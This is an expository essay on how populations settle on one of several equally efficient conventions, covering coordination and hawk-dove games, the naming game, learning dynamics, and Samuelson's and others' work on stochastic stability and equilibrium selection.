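# How populations settle on one of several equally efficient conventions

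## Games with several equally good conventions

A convention is a pattern of behaviour that people in a population follow because the others follow it, when a different pattern would have been just as stable. Driving on the left, for example, is safe in Britain and dangerous in France, but neither country would be better off had it started with the other's rule. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, gives an exact description of such patterns and a simple way to show that several of them can be stable. It is harder to explain why a population ended up with one and not another, especially when the patterns are equally good, because the explanation then lacks the obvious starting point that one pattern is better for everyone.

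### Equilibrium and convention

A game consists of players, the actions available to each, and a payoff for each player for every combination of actions. The payoff is a number that measures how good the result is for that player, whether in money, safety or offspring. Suppose two drivers approach each other on a road with no rule, and each must keep to the left or to the right. In the table below, the first number in each cell is the payoff of the driver who chooses the row, and the second is the payoff of the driver who chooses the column.

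| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player's best reply is the action that gives the highest payoff, given what the other player does. In the driving game, the best reply to left is left, and the best reply to right is right. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which everyone is playing a best reply, so nobody gains by changing alone. The game has two equilibria in which each driver chooses a side with certainty, both left and both right, and a driver who departs alone from either gets a lower payoff. In a third equilibrium, each driver tosses a coin, so they match half the time and get an average payoff of 1/2. This is an equilibrium because both sides of the road are equally good against an opponent who tosses a coin. But this also means that a driver loses nothing by abandoning the coin toss, so the equilibrium is unstable.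 Once slightly more than half of a population keeps left, keeping left is everyone's best reply. Driving is a coordination game, meaning that players do best by matching their choices.

The modern discussion of conventions began with the philosopher David Lewis in 1969. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), Lewis defines a convention as a regularity in a recurring situation that everyone follows, expects others to follow and wants everyone to follow if nearly everyone does. A different regularity could have served instead, and all of this is common knowledge. In *The Economics of Convention*, the economist Young (1996) calls a convention a pattern of behaviour that is "customary, expected and self-enforcing", and defines it more formally as an equilibrium that everyone expects in an interaction with more than one equilibrium. Young gives the example of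 New South Wales and Victoria, which long had no shared convention for rail gauges, so every train between Sydney and Melbourne needed a mechanical switch on the way.

Both accounts include expectations in the definition of a convention. This makes them hard to apply to animals and simple computer programs, and they may be too strict even for people. The philosopher Tyler Burge imagined an isolated society whose members believe, as a matter of religion, that theirs is the only possible language. Their language is surely still conventional. A definition without expectations avoids this problem by treating a convention as a self-enforcing pattern of behaviour in a population for which at least one other self-enforcing pattern was available.

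### What "equally efficient" covers

Two conventions are equally efficient if they give the same total payoff. Many games with several equilibria are not like this. In *Do People Play Nash Equilibrium?*, Mailath (1997) describes a team whose output depends on its least industrious member. Each member nets 5 if all work hard and 3 if all take it easy. Both outcomes are equilibria, the second because one person's extra effort achieves nothing while a colleague is slacking. One could argue that the team will work hard because everyone is better off that way, though it may not, since working hard is risky when others might slack. This argument doesn't apply when the totals are equal. Conventions with equal totals can still differ in other ways, and the term "equally efficient" covers three different situations.

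In the simplest of these games, the conventions differ only in their labels. Swapping "left" and "right" throughout the payoff table for the driving game leaves the table unchanged. The same is true of a game in which two friends want to dine together and do not care which of two restaurants they meet in. The payoffs in such a game cannot favour one convention over another, so any bias has to come from where the population started, from the agents, or from the way they respond to the names.

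In other games, the two conventions give everyone the same payoff once established, but a player who fails to match does worse with one than with the other. *Chimera and anticoordination states in learning dynamics* (Lugo, González-Avella and San Miguel, 2018) uses a payoff table in which players who match on L get 1 each and players who match on R get 1 plus a bonus. On a mismatch, the L player gets 0 and the R player loses an amount *b*. When the bonus is zero and *b* is 1, the conventions are equally efficient, but R is riskier. Game theorists call L risk-dominant here because it does better against an opponent equally likely to choose either action, earning 1/2 on average while R earns 0. R becomes the best reply only when more than two-thirds of the population already uses it.

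In the remaining case, the conventions give the same total payoff but divide it differently. Suppose the two friends have different tastes, so that meeting at Luigi's is worth 2 to the first and 1 to the second, and meeting at Fabio's is worth 1 to the first and 2 to the second. The total is 3 at either restaurant, so it gives no reason to choose one over the other, but each friend prefers a different one. Mailath describes a game with the same structure, in which an employer and a job applicant must agree on either a high or a low wage, or there is no job.

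All of these conventions are equally efficient, but evidence from one case does not automatically apply to another. For example, a population that nearly always settles on the same one of two interchangeable words is much more puzzling than one that nearly always settles on the safer plug.

### Hawk-dove, with a host and a visitor

Conflict games are another example that biologists and philosophers have argued over for decades. In the hawk-dove game, also called chicken or snowdrift, two players contest a good, and each may be aggressive (hawk) or yielding (dove). Each wants to be the hawk who meets a dove, and two hawks do worst. The payoffs below are among those in *Conflict and Convention in Dynamic Networks* (Foley, Forber and colleagues, 2018).

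| | Hawk | Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | 0, 0 | 1, 0.2 |
| **Dove** | 0.2, 1 | 0.6, 0.6 |

Suppose first that the players have no way of telling their positions apart, so that everyone must follow the same rule. All playing dove will not last, since a hawk among doves gets 1 where the doves get 0.6. All playing hawk will not last either, since a dove among hawks gets 0.2 where the hawks get nothing. What remains is a mixture. Let *p* be the probability that an opponent plays dove. Then

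- hawk earns *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*;
- dove earns *p* × 0.6 + (1 − *p*) × 0.2 = 0.2 + 0.4*p*.

A player is willing to mix only if hawk and dove have equal expected payoffs, which requires *p* = 0.2 + 0.4*p*, or *p* = 1/3. Everyone then plays dove a third of the time and earns 1/3 on average. In general, the probability of dove is *x*/(1 − *y* + *x*), where *x* is the payoff to dove against hawk and *y* is the payoff to dove against dove. This result is poor for everyone because two hawks meet in 4/9 of encounters and earn nothing.

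If each meeting takes place at one player's home, and players can act differently as host and as visitor, two stable arrangements appear.

| Convention | Host | Visitor | Host's payoff | Visitor's payoff | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | hawk | dove | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Host-guest | dove | hawk | 0.2 | 1 | 0.6 |

Researchers call the ownership convention "bourgeois" and the host-guest convention "paradoxical". Both are self-enforcing, because an agent facing a hawk gets 0.2 by yielding and 0 by fighting, while an agent facing a dove gets 1 by pressing the claim and 0.6 by sharing. An agent who is host and visitor equally often therefore averages (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6 under either convention, nearly twice what the mixture yields. With these payoffs, a population of unconditional doves would also average 0.6, but it would not last, because any one of them could do better by switching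 to hawk.

The two conventions give the same total payoff, but they are equally good for an individual only if that person hosts and visits equally often. Someone who hosts three meetings out of four averages 0.8 under the ownership convention and 0.4 under the host-guest convention, and so will prefer the ownership convention.

Arrangements of this sort are correlated equilibria, a notion that the mathematician Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. In the mixture above, fights occur because each player randomises independently. In a correlated equilibrium, the players follow a rule that bases their actions on a shared signal, such as a traffic light, and no player who has seen the signal gains by departing from the rule while the others follow it. Here the signal is whose home it is. A coin toss would work as well, with the first player playing hawk on heads and the second on tails. The two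 friends with different tastes can also use a coin. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, each earns an average of 2/3 if they randomise independently and 3/2 if they go together wherever a single toss sends them.

A shared signal can help players coordinate, but it doesn't determine which convention they follow. In the hawk-dove game, the host can play hawk and the visitor dove, or the reverse. Drivers could in principle stop at green. Greater rationality doesn't settle the choice either. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, proved that players with common prior beliefs must end in some correlated equilibrium if it is common knowledge that they all maximise expected utility. Both hawk-dove conventions are correlated equilibria, so this result doesn't determine which one the players will follow.

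Lewis would not have counted either rule as a convention. His definition requires everyone to prefer that everyone conform, but a visitor who yields to an aggressive host would much rather the host yielded too. The economist Robert Sugden and the philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf responded by dropping that requirement. This seems right, because rules about who gives way to whom are as self-enforcing as rules of the road and have alternatives that are just as viable.

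### The naming game

The naming game has as many possible conventions as there are words, whereas driving and hawk-dove have two each. Researchers have run it with simulated agents, people and language models. Its standard minimal form comes from *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, by Baronchelli, Felici and colleagues. A population of *N* agents has to name an object, and every agent begins with an empty list of words. At each step, a randomly chosen speaker and hearer meet. The speaker picks a word at random from its own list, or invents one if the list is empty. If the hearer already has that word, the meeting is a success, and both agents delete all their other words. If not, the hearer adds the word to its list.

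Early meetings mostly fail, and in a population of 1,000 about 500 different words come into circulation. Successful meetings then shorten the agents' lists, and the population settles rather suddenly on a single word. Baronchelli and colleagues give a short proof that it must reach consensus. From any state, one agent might speak twice to each of the others and use the same word every time. After the first meeting the hearer has that word on its list, and after the second it has no other. The chance of this particular run of 2(*N* − 1) meetings is tiny but never zero, so with unlimited time the probability of avoiding consensus forever is zero. The proof works for any word, so it doesn't show which word will win. Baronchelli (2017), in *A gentle introduction to the minimal Naming Game*, notes that earlier versions gave each word a weight that rose with success. The minimal version reaches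 consensus without weights.

Experimenters often use a variant that adds scores and drops the roles of speaker and hearer. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) uses a typical version. Its agents are large language models, the programs behind chatbots. Two of the 24 agents meet at random, and each picks a name from a pool of ten letters without knowing the other's pick. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they do not. Each agent has a record of its last five meetings: what it chose, what its partner chose, whether they matched, and its score. Agents get no reward for agreement across the population, and their instructions do not mention a population. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) cuts the pool to two words, which gives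 the driving table with different numbers. In both versions, the payoff for matching is the same whichever name the agents pick.

### How behaviour changes with experience

In a game where only the labels differ, even very clever players cannot work out which convention to adopt, because any argument for left is equally an argument for right. Skyrms (2014), in *Correlated convention*, calls this "the curse of symmetry" and quotes Dante's example of a man who starves between two equally tempting foods. The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten made the most ambitious attempt to derive a unique solution from rationality. Under their solution, the two indifferent friends choose between the restaurants at random and miss each other half the time.

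Talking beforehand would solve the friends' problem, but it is less certain to solve the employer and applicant's, because their talk is itself a bargain that could end in several ways. One option may also stand out. The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would meet a friend in New York if they couldn't arrange it beforehand, and most chose Grand Central Station at noon. But a large population can't easily talk things over, and often no option stands out. Mailath concludes that the best available justification for expecting equilibrium is that people learn to play it, a process that takes time and starts from some initial behavior.

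A learning dynamic is the rule agents use to change their behaviour with experience, together with the resulting process in the population. Most learning dynamics in use belong to one of three families, which differ mainly in what an agent has to know.

An agent who follows best-reply learning looks at what others have done and chooses the action that would give the highest payoff if they kept doing it. A driver who has met six cars on the left and four on the right keeps left. The agent needs to know how others have behaved and understand the payoffs, but doesn't need a theory of what others are thinking. Young and other economists added occasional mistakes, so that with a small probability the agent picks at random. Without these mistakes, a population that has reached one convention never leaves it.

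In replicator dynamics, a model from biology, an action spreads at a rate equal to its average payoff minus the average payoff in the whole population. If 60 per cent of drivers keep left, keeping left earns 0.6, keeping right earns 0.4, and the population averages 0.52. Left-driving then grows at a rate of 0.08 and right-driving shrinks at 0.12, and the process continues until everyone keeps left. Actions spread among animals because successful types leave more offspring, and among people usually through imitation, which requires agents to see how well others are doing. An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting states from which such a process, without noise, reaches it. The basins for keeping left and keeping right each cover half of the possible starting states. For the two plugs, the basin of the one that spares the fuse covers two-thirds.

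Reinforcement learning requires the least of an agent, who needs to notice only its own actions and payoffs. In the Roth-Erev version that Foley and colleagues use, an agent holds a weight for each action and chooses each action with a probability proportional to its weight. After every round, all the weights shrink slightly, by 1 per cent in many of their simulations, and the payoff is added to the weight of the action just taken. Suppose a host in the hawk-dove game begins with a weight of 1 on each action. Playing hawk against a yielding visitor raises the weight on hawk to 1.99 and lowers the weight on dove to 0.99, so the probability of playing hawk next time rises from 1/2 to about 2/3. Playing dove against an aggressive visitor earns 0.2 and raises the probability of dove only to about 55 per cent. A fight between two hawks earns nothing and leaves the probabilities unchanged. Because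 an agent keeps separate weights for hosting and visiting, it can learn to behave differently in the two roles without any notion of property or hospitality.

All three families can lead a population to a convention, and early accidents may matter in each, but the odds of reaching a particular convention may differ between them. The odds can also vary under a single learning rule. Foley and colleagues found that the two hawk-dove conventions arose equally often when agents met at random, but very unequally when agents learned whom to visit. Some philosophers, including Mandy Simons, Kevin Zollman and Cailin O'Connor, have argued that conventions can be more or less arbitrary, depending partly on how likely each was to emerge. On that view, two conventions with identical payoffs may still be far from equally arbitrary.

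## How Samuelson framed equilibrium selection

If the odds of reaching a convention depend on how people learn, a theory of which convention arises has to describe how they learn. The economist Larry Samuelson argued for this approach through the 1990s, often with Ken Binmore. In *Evolution and Game Theory*, Samuelson (2002) reduces the research on games to two questions: whether we should expect people to play an equilibrium and, if a game has several, which one we should expect. Mailath built his survey on the same questions and concluded that people do eventually play equilibria in a range of settings. Explaining a convention means answering the second question. Binmore and Samuelson, in *An Economist's Perspective On The Evolution Of Norms*, treat the evolution of social norms and the selection of an equilibrium as a single problem.

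### From refinements to learning

Game theorists had mostly tried to choose among equilibria by proposing refinements, which are extra conditions that an equilibrium must meet if the players are fully rational, and discarding the equilibria that failed them. Samuelson's doubts about this method are easiest to follow in the Ultimatum Game. One player, the proposer, offers the other, the responder, a share of a sum of money. The responder can accept or refuse, and after a refusal neither player gets anything.

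Many divisions are Nash equilibria of this game. For example, if every responder would refuse less than 40 per cent, the proposer's best reply is to offer 40 per cent and the responder's is to accept it. But a refinement called subgame perfection requires each player's plan to be rational at every point in the game, including points that play never reaches. A rational responder offered 1 per cent would take it, since the alternative is nothing. This leaves only the equilibrium in which the proposer keeps practically everything.

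People don't play the ultimatum game as subgame perfection predicts. In the first of many experiments, the most common offer was half the money, and responders often rejected smaller offers. In *Learning To Be Imperfect*, Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995) argued that subgame perfection fails because behaviour comes from trial and error rather than careful reasoning. They simulated large populations of proposers and responders who divided a pie of 40 units and learned according to replicator dynamics. Subgame perfection predicts an offer of 1 unit, the smallest possible, but when every strategy was equally common at the start, proposers settled on offering 9. Once low offers are rare, responders who refuse them lose very little, so learning does not eliminate these responders. As long as enough of them remain, proposers do better by offering more.

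The result also depended on who made mistakes. When one proposer in a hundred and one responder in a hundred misread the game, the usual offer was 7 out of 40. It rose to 9 when responders erred ten times as often as proposers, and fell to 3 when they erred a tenth as often. Gale and colleagues expected responders to err more, because refusing a small offer loses them little. Even an offer of 9 is well below the even split that people tend to propose, so the simulation doesn't fully explain the experiments. It does show that learning need not lead to the equilibrium the refinement selects.

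For conventions, refinements have a more basic limitation. A Nash equilibrium is strict if anyone who departs from it alone does worse, as with keeping left or keeping right. Mailath points out that backward and forward induction, the two most influential ideas in the refinement literature, cannot discriminate between strict equilibria. Samuelson (1998), in *Evolutionary Games and Equilibrium Selection*, starts instead from people who gradually discover that some strategies work better than others, and examines where that process leads.

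### Four time horizons

Where the process leads depends on how long one waits. Binmore and Samuelson (1994), in *Muddling Through*, distinguish four horizons.

| Horizon | What is happening | What decides behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Short run | The population has hardly moved | The starting state |
| Medium run | Behaviour begins to respond to payoffs | The starting state and the payoffs |
| Long run | The population reaches an equilibrium | The basin of attraction in which it started |
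| Ultralong run | Random shocks repeatedly move it from one equilibrium to another | How hard each equilibrium is to leave |

Suppose a new town has no rule of the road, and 60 per cent of drivers happen to keep left on the first day. In the short run, about 60 per cent still do. In the medium run, drivers find that keeping left is safer, and the share climbs. In the long run, everyone keeps left because of what happened on the first day. In the ultralong run, rare runs of mistakes have switched the town to the right and back so many times that the first day no longer helps explain which side people drive on. We can then ask only what share of the time the town spends under each rule. If it spends close to 100 per cent of the time under one rule, the process has selected an equilibrium.

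The names can mislead, because other economists use "long-run equilibrium" for what Binmore and Samuelson place in the ultralong run.

### Counting errors

The difference between the long run and the ultralong run is easy to see in a coordination game where one action is worth choosing only if more than 80 per cent of the population choose it, as with the following payoffs.

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
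| **X** | 5, 5 | 0, 4 |
| **Y** | 4, 0 | 4, 4 |

If a share *p* of the population plays X, X earns 5*p* on average, while Y earns 4 whatever the others do, so X earns more only when *p* is above 0.8. The game resembles Mailath's example of a team of workers, where X corresponds to working hard.

If agents always switch to the best reply, a population that starts with 85 per cent playing X ends up with everyone playing X, and one that starts with 75 per cent playing X ends up with everyone playing Y. Neither population changes after that. The starting state determines the outcome, and the payoffs only set the boundary between the two basins of attraction.

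Mailath, Kandori and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, and Young (1993) gave each agent a small chance ε in every period of doing something other than the best reply. Some combination of errors can then take the population from any state to any other, so it never gets stuck for good. In the long run, the share of time it spends in each state doesn't depend on where it began.

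Those shares depend on how many errors it takes to leave each equilibrium. In a population of 100 where everyone plays X, a little over 20 agents must err in the same period to make Y the best reply. When everyone plays Y, a little over 80 must err to make X the best reply. The chance that 20 particular agents all err together is ε²⁰, and for 80 agents it is ε⁸⁰. If ε is 1 in 100, leaving X is about 10¹²⁰ times as likely as leaving Y, so the population spends almost all of its time at Y. Making errors rarer increases the imbalance, because it reduces the chance of 80 simultaneous errors far more than the chance of 20.

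An equilibrium is stochastically stable if the population still spends a positive share of its time there when errors become vanishingly rare. Here only Y is stochastically stable, although everyone would earn more at X. Mailath describes stochastic stability as a new principle for choosing among equilibria. Unlike the older refinements, it can distinguish between strict equilibria.

In symmetric two-by-two games like this one, the result agrees with the simpler test of risk dominance. Against an opponent who picks either action with probability one half, X earns 2.5 and Y earns 4, so Y is risk-dominant. More generally, let *a* and *b* be the payoffs to X against X and against Y, and let *c* and *d* be the payoffs to Y against X and against Y. If both all-X and all-Y are strict equilibria, X is the best reply when its share of the population exceeds

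(*d* − *b*) / [(*a* − *c*) + (*d* − *b*)],

which in the example is 4/(1 + 4), or 80 per cent. X is risk-dominant when this threshold is below one half, or equivalently when *a* + *b* is greater than *c* + *d*. The equilibrium with the lower threshold is also the one that takes more errors to leave, so counting errors always favours the risk-dominant equilibrium, unless both thresholds are one half and the count is tied.

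### Two answers and the wait between them

Binmore and Samuelson's distinction between time horizons reconciles the two models' different conclusions about whether the starting state matters in the same game. The model without errors describes where a population will settle given its starting state, while the model with errors describes where it will spend its time once enough time has passed that the starting state no longer matters.

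Binmore, Samuelson and Vaughan (1995), in *Musical Chairs*, showed that both answers can come from a single process in which agents occasionally make mistakes. If the population is large enough, deterministic replicator dynamics approximate the process well over any finite period, but finding its behaviour as time goes to infinity requires the error-counting methods. The answers differ because of the order in which two limits are taken. If the population goes to infinity first, random fluctuations average out and the freak events never happen, whereas they recur endlessly if time goes to infinity while the population is still finite.

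Whether the ultralong run matters in practice depends on the waiting time. Binmore and Samuelson give an example with 100 agents, an error rate of 1 in 1,000, and a risk-dominant action that becomes the best reply once about a third of the others play it. In the model of Mailath and colleagues, the expected wait is about 1.7 × 10⁷² periods, which is far longer than the age of the universe even if a period lasts one second. At very low error rates, halving the rate makes the wait more than 8 billion times as long. The ultralong-run prediction is therefore of very little use for any real society, and the starting state is a better guide for a population like this one.

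According to *Basins of Attraction, Long-Run Stochastic Stability* (2000), populations change faster when they can move in small steps between intermediate steady states, and change can also be faster when people interact only with their neighbours. Binmore and Samuelson instead looked for faster change in the learning process itself.

### Muddling through

In the error-counting models, agents nearly always choose the best reply and depart from it only by rare accident. Binmore and Samuelson call such agents maximizers and replace them with "muddlers", whose ordinary learning is unreliable. A muddler keeps playing the same action until an occasional moment of taking stock, and then proceeds as follows:

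1. It compares its recent average reward, which includes an element of luck, with a fixed aspiration level.
2. If the reward is above that level, it keeps its action. If the reward falls short, it abandons the action.
3. After abandoning an action, it copies a randomly chosen member of the population, except that with a small probability it adopts the opposite action by mistake.

Because of luck, a muddler will sometimes abandon a good action or stay with a bad one, though it is more likely to abandon an action with a lower payoff. This makes it much easier for a population to leave an equilibrium. When everybody plays the same action, nobody can copy the other one until an agent adopts it by mistake. After that, bad luck and imitation can spread it one agent at a time until it passes the threshold. In the example with 100 agents, the expected wait falls from 1.7 × 10⁷² to about 300,000.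 When mistakes are very rare, halving their rate only about doubles the wait.

Muddling can also change which equilibrium the process selects. In one of Binmore and Samuelson's examples, agents who take stock abandon their actions with the following probabilities, so lower numbers are better.

| | Everyone else plays X | Everyone else plays Y |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays X** | 0 | 0.75 |
| **Agent plays Y** | 0.25 | 0.5 |

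The threshold between the two basins of attraction is exactly one half, so neither action is risk-dominant, and counting the errors needed to leave each equilibrium would produce a tie. But players are less satisfied at all-Y, where half of those who review their action abandon it, than at all-X, where none do.

This affects how strongly the population returns to each equilibrium after a disturbance. If 90 per cent play X, an X player who reviews their strategy abandons it with probability 0.075, and a Y player with probability 0.275. The number of X players is therefore almost four times as likely to rise next as to fall. If 90 per cent play Y, the probabilities are 0.475 for Y players and 0.675 for X players, so the number of Y players is only about 1.4 times as likely to rise as to fall. Departures from all-X are therefore much harder to sustain, and the ratio of time spent at all-X to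 time spent at all-Y grows roughly as (4/3)ᴺ, where *N* is the population size.

Maximizers leave an equilibrium by jumping over its whole basin in one period, so only the width of the basin matters. Muddlers cross the basin step by step against the pull of the better action, so the strength of that pull matters too. Let *g*ₓ(*k*) and *g*ᵧ(*k*) be the probabilities of abandoning X and Y when a share *k* of the population plays X. In a large population with rare mistakes, the process selects X if the average of ln *g*ᵧ(*k*) over *k* from 0 to 1 is higher than the average of ln *g*ₓ(*k*). Risk dominance depends on the same comparison without the logarithms. In the example, the plain averages are both 0.375, but the averages of the logarithms are −1 for Y and about −1.29 for X, so the process selects X.

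This effect does not require a tie. Binmore and Samuelson show that one can change the payoffs slightly to make Y risk-dominant, and muddlers will still end up at X. Maximizers playing the same game would end up at Y.

### Can such a theory yield any answer?

If replacing one plausible kind of learner with another can reverse the prediction, the theory may be able to produce whatever result its author wants. Error-counting models assume that agents err equally often in every state. In *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, Bergin and Lipman (1996) let the error rate vary with the state and proved that, for any long-run prediction of the model without errors, some set of small error rates produces nearly the same prediction. Any strict equilibrium can therefore be selected.

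In their example, action 1 earns 8 against itself and 0 against action 2, while action 2 earns 4 against action 1 and 6 against itself. Action 1 is the best reply only when more than 60 per cent of the population use it. About 40 per cent must therefore err for the population to leave all-1, where everyone uses action 1, and about 60 per cent must err for it to leave all-2. With a single error rate, the process selects all-2. But people at all-1 already earn the highest payoff in the game and have little reason to experiment. Suppose agents in the basin of all-1 err with probability ε^α, where α is greater than 1, and all others err with probability ε. In a population of *N*, the chance of leaving all-1 is then of the order of ε^(0.4α*N*), compared with ε^(0.6*N*) for leaving all-2. Once α is above 1.5, all-1 is harder to leave and the process selects it instead. If ε is 1 in 100, an α of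 1.5 means an error rate of 1 in 1,000 in the basin of all-1.

The reversal depends on how the error rates differ. If agents at all-1 made half as many errors as the others, however small ε became, the original prediction would stand. The difference must also be larger when the thresholds are further apart. By the same arithmetic, reversing the prediction in the game with the 80 per cent threshold requires an α above 4, which means an error rate below 1 in 100 million where others err once in 100.

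Binmore and Samuelson had already replied in 1994 to the complaint that a dynamic model's result depends on its details. They argued that this criticism misses the point. If changing the details changes which equilibrium arises, then the setting in which people learn and play a game matters, and a theory that leaves it out is incomplete. In their own model, the same payoff table can lead to different conventions, depending on how much the game matters to the people playing it. When agents abandon their actions mainly for reasons unconnected with the game, the process selects the risk-dominant equilibrium. When rewards in the game drive their decisions, it may select the equilibrium that pays everyone more.

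Even so, Binmore and Samuelson insist that a model's equations should follow from an explicit account of how individuals learn, not from arbitrary assumptions. They warn that evolutionary game theory could otherwise produce an "ever-growing menagerie of conflicting and uninterpreted results". They also tried to reduce the modeller's freedom by letting aspiration levels evolve. If luck follows a normal distribution, agents with lower aspirations do better because they are less inclined to abandon a good action after a bad draw. Aspirations then keep falling until the process selects the risk-dominant equilibrium. If extreme luck is common enough, aspirations eventually stop falling and either equilibrium may survive.

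Bergin and Lipman reached a similar conclusion from the opposite direction. They argued that economists need a model of why errors happen before they can rule out any pattern of error rates, not that every pattern is equally reasonable. Several later authors supplied such a model or looked for settings in which the pattern does not matter. According to Kolstad's *Evolution with endogenous mutations*, van Damme and Weibull modelled agents who weigh the payoff lost through errors against the cost of avoiding them. Such agents err less at the risk-dominant equilibrium, which restores the original prediction. Kolstad argues that this result depends on the agents' attention to lost payoffs and not on the cost of control. Lee, Szeidl and Valentinyi, in *Contagion and State Dependent Mutations*, found that when agents interact only locally, any given pattern of error rates leads to the risk-dominant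 equilibrium once the population is large enough.

Samuelson's position is convincing only if someone can observe the relevant details and check the predictions that follow from them. Binmore and Samuelson point to one such check. In their model, the equilibrium that pays everyone more has its best chance when the other, safer action earns more against an opponent who does not match it than against one who does. In Straub's eight experiments, the risk-dominant equilibrium was the most common outcome in seven, and the better-paying equilibrium appeared in the eighth, the only game with this feature. This is encouraging, but a single exception among eight games could have other explanations.

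### From unequal to equally efficient equilibria

Samuelson's leading examples concern equilibria that differ in payoff or in risk, so his results do not directly show how populations choose between equally efficient conventions. The Ultimatum Game is a partial exception, because every accepted offer divides the same 40 units. Equilibria with accepted offers therefore have the same total payoff but divide it differently, and proposers and responders have very different powers. Later authors applied the same framing to more evenly matched alternatives, as Foley and colleagues did with the ownership and host-guest conventions.

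In Samuelson's examples, the outcome depended on which convention had the higher payoff or the lower threshold. The two conventions in the driving game are equal in both, so details of the setting can have more influence. In Bergin and Lipman's calculation, for instance, α had to exceed 1.5 to reverse the prediction, but when both thresholds are one half, any α above 1 favours one convention.

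## Theory: when equal efficiency gives equal odds

A population is equally likely to settle on either of two conventions if swapping their names changes nothing that affects its behavior. Equal payoffs alone are not enough. A short proof shows exactly what has to stay the same when the names are swapped.

### The symmetry argument

Consider drivers who may keep left or right. A state of the population records everything that can affect what happens next, including what each driver does and remembers. Its mirror image is the same state with left and right swapped throughout, in memories as well as in actions. Suppose that four conditions hold:

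- Payoffs: swapping the names throughout the payoff table leaves the table unchanged.
- Learning: if a driver with certain experiences keeps left with some probability, a driver with the mirror-image experiences keeps right with the same probability. This applies to errors too.
- Matching: any two drivers are as likely to meet in a state as in its mirror image.
- Starting states: the population is as likely to start in any state as in its mirror image.

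Left and right are then equally likely to be the convention at every later date. A history is a sequence of states, and its probability is the probability of its first state multiplied by the probability of each step after that. The mirror-image history has an equally likely first state because the starting states are balanced, and equally likely steps because payoffs, learning and matching stay the same when left and right are swapped. Every history therefore has the same probability as its mirror image. The histories in which everyone keeps left on a given date are the mirror images of those in which everyone keeps right, so the two sets have the same total probability.

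The proof works for any number of conventions that are interchangeable in this way. If all ten letters in a naming game are interchangeable, each has a one in ten chance of winning. The proof also covers conventions that divide the payoff differently, as long as the relabelling swaps the people too. Luigi's and Fabio's are interchangeable only if the relabelling also swaps the two friends. The ownership and host-guest conventions are interchangeable only if it also swaps hosts and visitors.

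The equal odds apply across many possible histories. If a thousand isolated islands each developed a rule of the road under these conditions, about 500 would end up keeping left, but on any one island everybody would keep to the same side. A single country where everyone keeps left is therefore no evidence of bias. Ten isolated islands that all chose the same side would be better evidence, since without bias that would happen only once in 512 cases.

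In the ultralong run, the condition on starting states is unnecessary, because errors leave only one possible set of long-run shares of time under each convention. If the other three conditions hold, the mirror image of that set is also possible, so the two must be identical and the population spends equal time under each convention. But Binmore and Samuelson's waiting times are so long that a real population may never reach a second convention.

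The four conditions are sufficient but not necessary. When one fails, the odds may become unequal, though sometimes they don't.

### Why reason alone cannot choose

Relabelling also explains why Harsanyi and Selten's theory has the two indifferent friends toss coins. They wanted a theory that selects one equilibrium for every game from its payoffs, whatever the actions are called. Suppose such a theory selected "left" in the driving game. Swapping the names leaves the payoff table unchanged, so the theory must still select "left". But the action it selected before the swap is now called "right". The only equilibrium that avoids this contradiction is the one in which each driver tosses a coin, because swapping the names does not change it.

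The same reasoning applies to the friends with different tastes. A theory that treats them alike cannot select the outcome where both go to Luigi's, because swapping the friends and the restaurants leaves the game unchanged but turns that outcome into both going to Fabio's. It must select the equilibrium where each friend independently goes to their favourite with probability 2/3, which gives both of them less than meeting at either restaurant would.

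A learning process avoids this problem because it can settle on different conventions in different runs. The theory must give a single answer, so that answer has to treat the conventions symmetrically, whereas a learning process only has to be equally likely to reach each one.

Vincent Crawford and Hans Haller's *Learning How to Cooperate* (1990) shows how rational players can settle on one of several equally good actions. The players face the same coordination game repeatedly and have no shared names for the actions. In the first round, they can do no better than choose at random. Once they match, their successful action stands out from the rest, and both can repeat it. With two actions, the first match takes two rounds on average and comes within five rounds in 97 per cent of cases. With three actions, they can match by the second round, because if they mismatch in the first and each sees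 what the other did, both can move to the action that neither chose.

History can therefore replace labels, but only if the players share it and interpret it in the same way. After a match in the two-action game, the players will match again if they both repeat their actions or both switch. Repeating is surely the more natural reading, but the payoffs don't favour it. Two strangers from a large population have no previous rounds in common, so in population models agents learn from what others have done.

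### Equal payoffs with unequal risk

Conventions with the same payoff can still fail the condition on payoffs. The numbers in the following game are the row player's payoffs.

| | Against X | Against Y |
|---|---|---|
| **X** | 2 | 0 |
| **Y** | 1 | 2 |

Everyone earns 2 under either convention, but swapping the labels X and Y would change the payoff table, because when an X player meets a Y player, the Y player gets 1 and the X player gets nothing. If a share *p* of the population plays X, an X player earns 2*p* on average and a Y player earns *p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 − *p*. X is the best reply only when *p* is above 2/3, so Y has the larger basin of attraction.

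The odds depend on where populations start as well as on the relative size of the basins. If every initial share of X players from 0 to 1 is equally likely, Y arises twice as often as X. If each of 100 agents chooses its first action by tossing a coin, the share of X players is nearly always close to one half, and populations start with the two-thirds majority needed for X to arise only about once in 2,300 cases.

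In the ultralong run, Y is stochastically stable, since leaving all-Y takes errors by two-thirds of the population and leaving all-X takes errors by one-third. This doesn't depend on every error being equally likely. Staudigl (2012), in *Stochastic stability in asymmetric binary choice coordination games*, compares three common rules for agents who nearly always choose the best reply:

- With uniform errors, an agent is equally likely to err whatever the error costs.
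- Under logit choice, the probability of an error falls exponentially with the payoff the agent gives up.
- Under probit choice, agents misjudge payoffs by normally distributed amounts, and the probability of an error falls even faster, roughly exponentially with the square of the loss.

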